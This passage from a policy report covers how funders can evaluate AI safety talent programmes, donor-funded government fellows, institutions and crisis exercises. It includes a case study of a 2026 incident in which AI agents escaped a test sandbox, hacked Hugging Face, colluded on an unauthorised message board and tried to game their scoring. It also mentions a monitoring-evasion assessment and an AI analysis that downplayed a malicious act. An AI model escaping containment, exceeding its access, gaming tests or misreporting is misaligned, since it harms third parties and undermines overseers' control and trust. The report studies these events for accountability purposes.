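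I know of no programme evaluation that measures how many people could drop their work within a week.

How many experts are available in a crisis depends on their employers as much as on the experts. Suppose five experts each have a 40 per cent chance of getting leave at short notice. If they work for five employers who decide independently, the chance that at least two will get it is 66 per cent. If one agency employs all five and makes a single decision for the group, the chance is 40 per cent. The evaluator should therefore count employers as well as experts.

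### What the training programmes have published

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety training programmes, including BlueDot, MATS and Horizon, which places technology experts in US government offices and think tanks. She found that none had published any comparison group, and none had chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

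| Programme | Published result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | No definition, denominator or method |
| MATS, 2024 | 78% of respondents in alignment work | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate |
| MATS, 2025 | 83–100% of each cohort's respondents linked to an AI safety organisation | 123 respondents to an opt-in survey |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni in AI safety or security | Figure given only in recruitment posts |
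| GovAI and eight other fellowships | About 80% of alumni in AI safety | One researcher's reading of over 600 profiles |
| Horizon | Over 150 people placed in technology policy in three years | Horizon's own count |

Because some alumni did not answer MATS's 2024 survey, the true share doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of them were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. The figure that includes GovAI, a research institute that trains people for AI governance, comes from Chris Clay, and Żurek advises caution about it. Horizon's count appears in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, while Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Both may be right, but an evaluator should ask whether the larger number includes people who were never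 fellows.

Someone should also check the reports against their own data. In its 2025 results, MATS concludes that alumni credit connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills, but its table lists new skills first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30 and connections with 24. MATS does warn readers to treat the results as an upper bound because the survey attracts successful alumni.

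To estimate their counterfactual impact, the programmes mostly ask participants what they would have done otherwise. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. That may be true of many, but their willingness to take part unpaid doesn't mean they could have done without a mentor.

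Coefficient's own survey of 329 people has similar problems. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) says Coefficient found respondents partly through organisations it was funding, and warns that respondents may have had its grantees in mind when they answered. Only six listed MATS among their top four influences, and five listed BlueDot's online course. The survey dates from 2023 and mainly covers 2020 to 2022, when both programmes were young, so it is of little use for judging either today. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. According to MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, Coefficient has also done detailed, unpublished internal studies of MATS.

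Kidd adds that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have joined eventually. That aim is reasonable but less useful to a funder preparing for a crisis. If a window opens every five years on average, someone who joins a year early has an 18 per cent chance of being there for one they would otherwise have missed.

The best evidence on placement comes from outside AI. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from four US public service fellowships. The finalists reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows. The study compared how each group's employment changed after the application, which removes fixed differences between the groups. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to work in government. The gap shrank but lasted at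 least eight years.

A programme that takes credit for every fellow's government career claims far too much, because 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point. If a fellowship cost a hypothetical $200,000 per person, each additional government employee in the first year would cost about $670,000. The result may not apply to AI specialists, who have well-paid alternatives. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes a less encouraging review, which found that three earlier technology fellowships needed to do more to keep graduates in government.

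AI safety programmes could run a similar comparison cheaply. They score their applicants and reject most, and Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. Most of the outcomes are on public profiles, though the programmes would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS made offers to about 120 of the roughly 600 applicants who had reached the last stage. If 80 per cent of 120 fellows and 60 per cent of 120 narrowly rejected applicants worked in AI safety 18 months later, the difference would be 20 points, give or take 11. With 30 people in each group, the margin would be 23 points, so smaller programmes would have to pool their data.

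Such a study would measure a programme's effect on borderline applicants, which might be much larger or smaller than its effect on the strongest ones. It also wouldn't show whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. If employers would have done so half the time, a programme that adds 30 people per 100 to government offices improves only 15 of those appointments. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published anything on this. Evaluators would have to ask employers about their second choices, preferably soon after the hiring.

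### Funded staff in government

In October 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through Horizon. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune, including the donor's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain AI companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest, and describes them as the AI industry's people in Congress.

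In a notice that Binghamton University published, Horizon argues for the fellowship on the grounds that the government needs people who understand technologies like AI, and that its fellows meet this need. They may well do so, but even if nobody screens for beliefs, most of the applicants and teachers can still come from one donor's network and share a single viewpoint.

Defenders can also point out that companies buy access of their own. Shaw (2026) reports that a nonprofit backed partly by Google and Amazon connects AI companies with the congressional staff who oversee AI legislation. The companies' access is a good reason for Congress to want advice from other sources, but it doesn't answer Stretton, who could object to both arrangements.

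The better defence of donor-funded technical staff is that government hires too slowly for a crisis. Linos and colleagues put the average federal hiring time at 98 days, so an expert who applies on the day of an AI disaster may start work too late to influence the response. Experts have to be in place beforehand, and if Congress won't pay for enough of them, donors are one of the few alternatives.

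Backlash is a risk even if the fellows behave impeccably. In July 2026 Rep. Gooden's office (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign-linked groups active in AI advocacy were breaking disclosure laws. Government posts can also disappear for unrelated reasons. The Trump administration abolished the Presidential Management Fellows programme, one of the four that Linos and colleagues studied, as Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025) reports. A funder can add the risk of closure to the decay rate. If a placement programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of closing suddenly, *d* rises from 0.15 to 0.25, and the value of the drafting team's kind of readiness falls from $50 million to $40 million. Even $40 million is probably too high, because opponents have most reason to investigate a fellow's funding when the fellow is helping to write an important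 bill.

An evaluator should therefore record what share of the fellows' salaries the largest donor pays, whether the host office discloses that share, who chose the fellows, and how many would keep their posts if the donor left. Several donors with different views would help more than a statement of neutrality.

### Institutions

An institution in this field may be a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or a non-profit that officials rely on.

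| Indicator | How to measure it | What it should predict | How a grantee could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | List what it can demand without a new law, and when it last did so | Whether it can act in the first week | Cite powers it has never used |
| Secure funding | Months of unrestricted money, and the largest donor's share | Whether it will survive and can spend at once | Count pledges, or money tied to other projects |
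| Technical staff | Have an outside engineer review recent work | Whether it can work out what went wrong | Give policy staff technical titles |
| Access to models | Read the agreements, and time a request | Whether it can test the system involved | Count access that a company can withdraw |
| Trust across parties | Ask each party's staff whom they would call, without naming the institution | Whether it stays useful after an election | Choose the people to be interviewed |

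Historical cases support some of these better than others. CEPI could promise Moderna money within about two weeks because it had uncommitted funds. Carnegie's network was useful to Nunn and Lugar partly because both parties trusted it. Bioethicists did much better in the United States than in Europe, where doctors' societies kept their authority. The case for technical staff and access to models rests mostly on common sense, since investigating a system requires both engineers and access to it.

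Evaluators can easily overrate legal authority, because regulators may not use it. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, complains that the EU has barely enforced its Digital Services Act against social media companies and fears that its AI Act will be enforced just as weakly. A regulator that has never demanded a document from a company may need months to do it for the first time. Evaluators should therefore check whether a regulator has used its powers in ordinary years, even in small ways that led to no penalty, such as demanding documents.

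A strength in one row can't make up for a complete lack in another. Excellent engineers can't investigate a model they have no access to, and an institution with engineers and access but no money may close before the crisis.

### Policy ideas

| Indicator | How to measure it | What it should predict | How a grantee could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Ask a legislature's own lawyers to review it | How soon a bill could follow a request | Call a list of principles a draft |
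| Costing | Get an outside estimate for government and companies | Whether it survives the first budget questions | Leave out the costs to companies |
| Criticism by opponents | Read the hostile reviews and the changes that followed | Whether it contains harmful or unworkable clauses | Choose mild critics |
| A named official to carry it | Ask the official privately what they would do with it | Whether anyone will push it through | Name someone who once took a meeting |
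| Update for current AI | Apply its definitions to the latest incidents | Whether it covers the system that causes the crisis | Change the date and little else |

The evidence for insisting on finished legal text is mixed. Senate staff copied language from the Massachusetts health law into a draft of the Affordable Care Act, but Carter and three aides wrote the Nunn-Lugar bill during the crisis. Having the text ready probably saves time, and drafting it exposes problems that someone writing a policy paper can avoid. Still, a team without a draft may be able to write one quickly if its members know the subject and have worked with legislative staff.

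A named official who supports the plan may matter more. Replying to a reader who raised Friedman's theory, the head of CeSIA argued that in a crisis governments pick up plans that have "champions already in place" and come from sources they already trust. This is one advocate's experience, but it fits the case of Nunn and Lugar. Officials change jobs, so the evaluator should check at least once a year whether the plan still has a supporter in office.

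An idea can do well on most of these measures and still not be adopted. Experts have long wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, a fairly cheap precaution that even the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned. According to the CeSIA essay, no country had made screening mandatory by mid-2026. A funder shouldn't rate the idea lower for that, since there may have been no opportunity to adopt it, but she should ask which official would champion it if an opportunity came.

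The easiest item to test is whether a policy draft has been kept up to date. An outside lawyer could check in an afternoon whether a draft written for the chatbots of 2023 also covers today's agents.

### Researchers or advocates

Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy estimated in 2025 that US organisations working on AI governance had about 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. His organisation did advocacy in Washington and had failed to get funding, so he had an interest in the answer, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if his counts were quite inaccurate. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (Clay, 2025) similarly finds that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, although few people in the field consider research its most neglected career.

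The head of CeSIA wants at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. He argues that companies and governments already ignore cheap, well-understood safety measures, so more research would also go unused. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Persuading them takes repeated meetings with different people, but funders tend to see a second group with the same message as redundant. In 2023, industry had 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI, and civil society had 12. He runs an advocacy group and tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

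His critics worry about what the advocates would achieve. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thinks pressure to act early will lock in bad rules. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, warns that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, for example by inspiring people to start new AI companies. Others expect a crisis to create the political will to act, but think governments will then lack technical tools, such as ways to verify an international agreement. If they are right, a funder should pay for research on those tools now.

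Recent events lend some support to each side. One ControlAI employee in Canada helped form a cross-party group of legislators and triggered parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. By mid-2026, 39 members of the US Congress, 18 of them Republicans, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But AI also became far more prominent in those years, and the CeSIA essay concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more to alert politicians to cyber risk than all civil society groups combined. CeSIA, itself an advocacy group, tried to use that moment but was too slow, by its head's own account.

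The ratio can't settle the argument. Suppose the field's output depends on researchers *R* and advocates *A* in this simple way:

$$\text{output} = R^{a} A^{1-a}$$

The best split of researchers to advocates is then *a* to 1 − *a*. If research and advocacy matter equally, *a* is 0.5 and the field should have one researcher per advocate, as CeSIA's head suggests. If *a* is 0.78, the present ratio of 3.6 to 1 is right. Nobody has measured *a*. A modest shift towards advocates looks sensible, since training programmes already produce many researchers, but the evidence doesn't support a particular target. The count also misses people who do both jobs, as Ashton Carter did when he helped write the Harvard study and briefed the senators.

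Advocates' work is at least measurable. The CeSIA essay scores policymakers on a scale from awareness of the problem to championing a solution at some political sacrifice, and a reader suggested more visible steps, such as a public statement or a first concrete action. A grantee could inflate the result by choosing legislators who were already moving up, so the evaluator should pick the names and rescore them every year, because people also move down. Representative Ted Lieu once said that advanced AI systems "freaked" him out and called for regulation. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that a year later, amid heavy industry lobbying, he was unconvinced that Congress had to act.

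### A scorecard for an invented institute

The Harbour Institute is a fictional organisation with twelve staff in Washington, a draft law on investigating AI incidents and a small fellowship. An evaluator visits in December 2026. For each finding, she records separately how confident she is that it is true and how confident she is that it predicts performance in a crisis.

| Indicator | Finding | Rating | Sure of finding | Trust as predictor |
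|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number trained | 60 in three years, 9 of them senior | Fair | High | Low |
| In the field after two years | 28 of 40, with 6 untraced, so 70–85% | Good | Medium | Medium |
| In the field after five years | Too early to know | None | – | – |
| Government posts | 11, of which 7 end within a year | Fair | High | Medium |
| Free within a week | 3, all from one employer | Weak | High | Low |
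| Legal authority | None, but a regulator shares incident reports | Weak | High | Low |
| Secure funding | 14 months' reserves, 80% from one donor | Fair | High | Medium |
| Technical staff | 2 engineers with good recent work | Fair | Medium | Low |
| Access to models | Same as any paying customer | Weak | High | Low |
| Trust across parties | Named by 5 of 10 Democratic offices and 1 of 10 Republican | Weak | Medium | Medium |
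| Legal text | Complete bill that legislative lawyers call usable | Good | High | Low |
| Costing | Own estimate only | Weak | High | Low |
| Criticism by opponents | 2 hostile reviews, 1 serious objection unanswered | Fair | High | Low |
| Named official | One is interested, none has committed | Weak | Medium | Medium |
| Update for current AI | Revised in October 2026, covers agents | Good | High | Low |

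No line gets high trust as a predictor, because nobody has tested any of them on AI governance. Averaging them would also mislead, because the good draft would partly offset the lack of anyone to champion it. The evaluator can instead use the findings to revise her earlier guesses. She had put the chance that legislators would work from a team's draft at 40 per cent. If Republicans control the committee, and only one Republican office in ten thinks of calling the institute, 15 per cent may be closer. With the other numbers unchanged, *q* falls from 0.02 to 0.0075, and the value of the institute's readiness without upkeep falls from $50 million to about $19 million.

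## Testing capacity with exercises and real incidents

The Harbour Institute's scorecard relies mostly on untested indicators. A funder can test some of them without waiting for a catastrophe, either by asking a grantee to respond to an invented crisis or by studying what grantees do in real incidents that do limited harm. Exercises are cheap, and she can run them whenever she likes. Incidents provide better evidence because they involve real politicians and companies, but she can't choose when they happen.

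### Designing an exercise

In a tabletop exercise, participants read a scenario and explain what they would do. A facilitator adds new information at set times, observers take notes, and someone writes a report afterwards. In a functional exercise, people do the work instead of describing it. A functional exercise is the better test for a team that drafts laws, because it shows whether the team can actually produce a bill by the deadline.

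Suppose a facilitator starts an exercise by emailing the Harbour Institute one Monday morning, without warning. In the scenario, an AI agent at a logistics company has stopped deliveries to hospitals in three states, and the chair of a Senate committee wants legal text within 72 hours. At noon the company disputes the facts. On Tuesday the chair's staff ask for a version that a Republican could sponsor, and on Wednesday the institute's director can't be reached. Retired legislative staff play the committee. Someone outside the institute should write the scenario, or it will probably suit the draft the institute already has.

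| What to record | How | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a usable draft | Stop the clock when a legislature's lawyer accepts the text as a starting point | A fast draft that the lawyer sends back |
| Who is called | Log each call, who suggested it and whether anyone answered | One employee has all the phone numbers |
| Which decisions stall | Note when the team first needed each decision and when someone made it | Everyone waits for the director |
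| Mistakes | Ask an engineer to mark false statements about the AI system | Errors survive into the final text |

One exercise can teach a funder far more than one missed policy window. Suppose a strong team delivers a usable draft in time 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent. If she starts at even odds, a failure should lower her belief that the team is strong to 22 per cent:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.70} \approx 0.22$$

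A missed window lowered the same belief only to 48 per cent. But the exercise tests just one of the guesses behind *q*, which is how likely legislators who want a law are to work from this team's draft. It doesn't test whether they will want a law or pass it, because that depends on people who aren't taking part in the exercise.

### What exercises have found

Pandemic exercises often identified real problems. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British simulation of severe influenza. The organisers concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons. The public inquiry into COVID-19 later heard that the government had fully dealt with only eight of them when the pandemic began. One reason was that officials had put the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

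In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a new influenza virus making 110 million Americans ill and killing 586,000. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states struggled to get supplies. The draft report dates from October 2019, so American officials had about three months to act on it before Covid-19 arrived, while British officials had more than three years after their own exercise.

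Both exercises exposed real weaknesses well before they mattered, but did little good because few people fixed them. This may be why Ledesma's team found no clear link between such exercises and lower COVID-19 mortality. The choice of scenario also matters. British planners mostly worried about influenza, but a smaller exercise in February 2016, Alice, used the coronavirus disease MERS. Its participants raised contact tracing and quarantine, which became central in 2020.

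AI exercises are newer. In June and September 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with staff from AI companies and other agencies. It drew on them for a playbook on sharing information about such incidents, published in January 2025. That is a decent result, and a funder could now ask CISA, OpenAI and Hugging Face whether anyone consulted the playbook in July 2026. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build powerful AI, reported in 2024 on 43 games. They stressed how destabilising such races were and how much depended on international cooperation. Their impressions can't show whether any players acted differently when they returned to their jobs.

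A funder who pays for an exercise should also pay for someone to return a year later and count how many of the problems the exercise revealed have been fixed by the organisation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them got out of their supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

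This was only a partial test because the harm was small. It could show who had the skill and access to investigate and whom officials would call, but not what politicians would do if voters were frightened.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, produced the main outside account. On 28 July it proposed how independent researchers should investigate such incidents, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out 29 days later. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, who works at the non-profit Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 had joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

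METR wrote its proposal after the break-in, but it already had most of what it needed to investigate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had taken part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside their own companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In February METR had published its rules for protecting confidential information, and on 26 June it published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that played a small part in the break-in less than two weeks later. OpenAI therefore already knew METR's people and how they handled secrets. Carnegie's arms-control network and CEPI had a similar advantage.

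Donors paid for much of this. The Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors, announced its support in October 2024. On 14 August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. Some of those donors may have committed after the break-in, so an evaluator shouldn't count the whole sum as preparation. The companies also gave METR access to their models and let it use them for free. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but OpenAI covered model use that METR valued at about $400,000.

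Without METR, people would still have learned a good deal, because Hugging Face published its own analysis of the attack, and OpenAI described the message boards at a security conference before METR's report appeared. But outsiders would probably have known less about why the agents joined in. OpenAI might have invited another organisation, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but few others could have started as quickly as METR.

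The investigation was also much narrower than METR had wanted.

| Access METR proposed in July | What it got in August |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | Not the main one, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7–13 July, including the agents' reasoning |
| Interview staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
| Search the training data | Out of scope, as was the question of how the behaviour arose |
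| Retrain models without parts of that data | Not done |

OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises and later let them return twice, for six days altogether. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on AI models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models under investigation. At least once, the resulting analysis made a malicious act look more innocent than it was. METR itself had two security incidents earlier in the year, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Donors can pay for better security and for independent ways to read transcripts, but they can't buy access that a company refuses to give.

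In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in the Guardian that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency* summarises their proposal for a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board, with power to compel documents and testimony. The two lawyers and the engineer were drafting something very similar in 2023. Arnold and Llerena wrote that they had worried about weak reporting rules for a while, so their concern predated the break-in. Their funders should ask whether they also had legal text ready. The bipartisan proposal for a cyber and AI review board came two months later, but connecting it to Arnold and Llerena's proposal would require process tracing.

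The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already kept a public monitor of AI incidents. An AI system wrote part of the monitor's 10 August entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). The monitor is useful for counting incidents but has no power to investigate them.

Senators did turn to METR. Senator Bernie Sanders chose Ajeya Cotra, another of the three investigators, as one of the experts for a private briefing on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. METR's president gave the Senate written testimony two weeks later. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, IAPP reported. An evaluator could ask Hawley's staff whom they consulted when writing the questions. Without an incident, she could only ask officials whom they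 would consult if one happened.

### Did the break-in cause the White House Accord?

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. There is little evidence that the attack in July led to the outside report in August, or that the report led to the agreement in September, although the sequence looks like a policy window opening as expected.

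*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the pledge came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) combines Gold's reporting with Politico's. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before the companies met Trump. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. These people are all executives or officials, not grantees.

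The break-in may still have mattered, perhaps because it was why Zuckerberg and Johnson were talking about AI safety at all. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois had cited the break-in on 4 September when they called for an industry-wide safety pact. The Accord is roughly what they asked for, but Zuckerberg could easily have had the same idea without them.

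Other causes contributed before and after July. On 2 June, five weeks before the break-in, Trump had signed an order on the review of frontier AI models, and the big AI companies welcomed it (Fortune, 2026). By mid-September technology executives were themselves asking for regulation (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026), though the break-in may have prompted some of them. The administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised that approach on the day of the signing (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Johnson offered no legislation that day (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Some companies may also have wanted a mild agreement to head off a stricter law.

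AI companies sign such pledges in ordinary times too. Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. At two pledges in three years, the chance of another within 11 weeks of the break-in was about 13 per cent anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers from here on, that if the break-in had any influence it raised this to 40 per cent, and that an evaluator starts at even odds that it had some. The Accord should then raise her belief in its influence to about 75 per cent:

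$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.13} \approx 0.75$$

The story of the dinner is evidence that the break-in had no influence. If reporters are half as likely to hear such a story when the break-in had influence as when it had none, her confidence that it had influence falls to 61 per cent. Even if it did, 13 out of every 40 such pledges would have come anyway, so the chance that there would have been no accord by then without the break-in is 0.61 × 27/40, or about 41 per cent. The chance that there would have been none without METR's report must be lower, unless the report mattered in some way that the break-in alone did not.

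### Checking whether the promises were kept

The Accord originally had no timetable or penalties. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed with the government's AI task force in early December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

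The six companies made 30 promises in total, 18 of them due in December. None had fallen due as of 6 December. A funder can check most of them in an afternoon in February, but a full score wouldn't prove that AI is safer. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep its audit promise just by signing a contract.

The choice of auditors will also test earlier grants. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and in October it published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Few organisations have done anything similar. But the companies have promised to hire auditors, and METR's standard policy is not to take payment for an assessment like the one in August. If the contracts go to accounting firms, donors will have funded a skill that this auditing policy doesn't use, though the auditors might still borrow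 METR's methods.

The June order shows how hard it can be to check a government's own preparations. The administration kept the order's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was still secret on 6 October. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials used the framework well in July.

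### Legal powers in California and Brussels

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Taxpayers fund the attorney general's office, and its lawyers had spent much of 2025 examining OpenAI's corporate restructuring. They therefore had the power to sue and some knowledge of the company without help from AI safety donors.

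Donors may deserve more credit for California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, because groups that depend on donations campaigned for it. Those groups' funders should find out which claims in the complaint rely on that law. If the state could have brought the same case under decades-old consumer-protection statutes, the 2025 law contributed little to this response.

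Around the time of METR's report, California's legislature also passed SB 813, a bill on independent organisations that would verify the safety of AI systems. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers the report and the bill together. But the bill dates from early 2025, so the break-in could at most have helped it pass its final votes.

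The European Commission has had its powers only since 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Act began to let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Legislators had set the date in 2024, so it fell just after the break-in by chance. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Each had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

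Public money paid for most of this capacity, but donors helped. The Future of Life Institute, a donor-funded advocacy group, was among those that lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which supervises those models. A new regulator might well have opened a case against some large AI company in its first months anyway.

It is unclear whether the powers cover the break-in, which took place before they took effect. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers internal testing, as The Next Web reported in October. An evaluator scoring the Commission in June 2026 would have rated its legal authority highly, because its powers were about to begin and were backed by large fines. A few lawyers could have spotted the question about the research exemption a year earlier by taking some time to run a tabletop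 exercise about an accident during internal testing.

### Reviewing a grant portfolio within 90 days

People soon forget details and messages get deleted, so a funder should begin a review in the week an incident becomes public. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in the second half of July, and a 90-day review begun that week would have ended in October. It would have covered METR's report and the signing of the Accord but missed California's suit, the Commission's plans and every deadline under the Accord. The review should therefore end with a list of dates for follow-up.

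| Days | Task |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | List every grant that was meant to help in an incident like this one, before anyone knows which did. Ask grantees to keep drafts, messages and call logs |
| 8–30 | Log each response by a government or company. Note which organisation, legal power, proposal or person already existed, and who had paid for it |
| 31–60 | Interview officials, company staff and opponents without first naming the grantee. Write down at least two rival explanations for each response |
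| 61–80 | Estimate how likely each response was without the grant. Pay an outsider to argue for a higher figure |
| 81–90 | Revise the estimates of *q* and the decay rate, list what was missing, and set dates for checking promises |

Drawing up the list in the first week keeps unused grants in the review. A funder who starts from the successful responses will find METR and perhaps a few others, and will never ask why nobody called the rest. She should also avoid counting every poor result as a separate failure. If five grantees all got nowhere because Congress was busy with the midterm elections, she should treat that as one finding, mostly about Congress rather than the grantees.

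Each grant then gets a page of its own. This is how the page for the fictional Harbour Institute might look in October 2026:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the grant leave in place? | Twelve staff and a complete draft law on investigating AI incidents |
| Who used it, and when? | Three Democratic aides called in the first week. No Republican office did |
| How did it perform? | The draft covered chatbots but not agents, and the revision took until October |
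| What else could explain the result? | The midterm elections left little time for new bills |
| What would have happened without the grant? | The aides would probably have called a university law clinic and got a rougher draft |
| What was missing? | A Republican sponsor, and an engineer free to help in July |
| What did anyone promise? | One official will comment on the new draft by 15 January |
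| Which estimate changes? | Decay rate, from 15 to 30 per cent a year |

If the institute's readiness decays faster, it loses more value without upkeep, so upkeep is worth more. The outdated draft therefore counts against the institute's past work but strengthens the case for paying someone to keep the text current, provided they do it.

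## Choosing, renewing and ending grants in quiet years

After the break-in at Hugging Face, a funder could log responses and interview officials. In most years she has no such evidence, but her grants still come up for renewal. The MacArthur Foundation, one of those that claim credit for the Nunn-Lugar Act, faced this problem on a far larger scale. Over four decades it made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. It announced in February 2021 that it would leave the field, a year before Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats.

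### What MacArthur's evaluators measured

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation made nuclear weapons one of its "Big Bets", large programmes with a time limit and an ambitious goal. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used to make nuclear bombs, and to eliminate existing stocks. From October 2014 to June 2020 the programme made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million in total, to 88 organisations. These figures come from *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) by ORS Impact, a consultancy that had been following the programme for the foundation since 2017.

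Under the strategy, grantees would write credible proposals, build contacts with officials and keep rival governments talking. By 2025, this would help to stabilise the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, institutions and habits that limit nuclear weapons. A stable regime would then make possible an international agreement on bomb material by 2030. ORS Impact interviewed and surveyed grantees and outside experts, read grant reports, and drew on two other organisations' analyses of Congress. It then asked whether progress so far made the later results clearly likely, which evaluators call a "line of sight" to those results.

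There was good evidence for the early steps in the chain. Grantees' proposals had reached senior congressional staff, and grantees had kept communication channels open between hostile governments. They had also contributed to progress in four cases. The United States closed a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and funded research into running submarines on uranium that is much less useful for bombs. Japan moved towards a solution for its excess plutonium, and Finland moved towards one for long-term storage.

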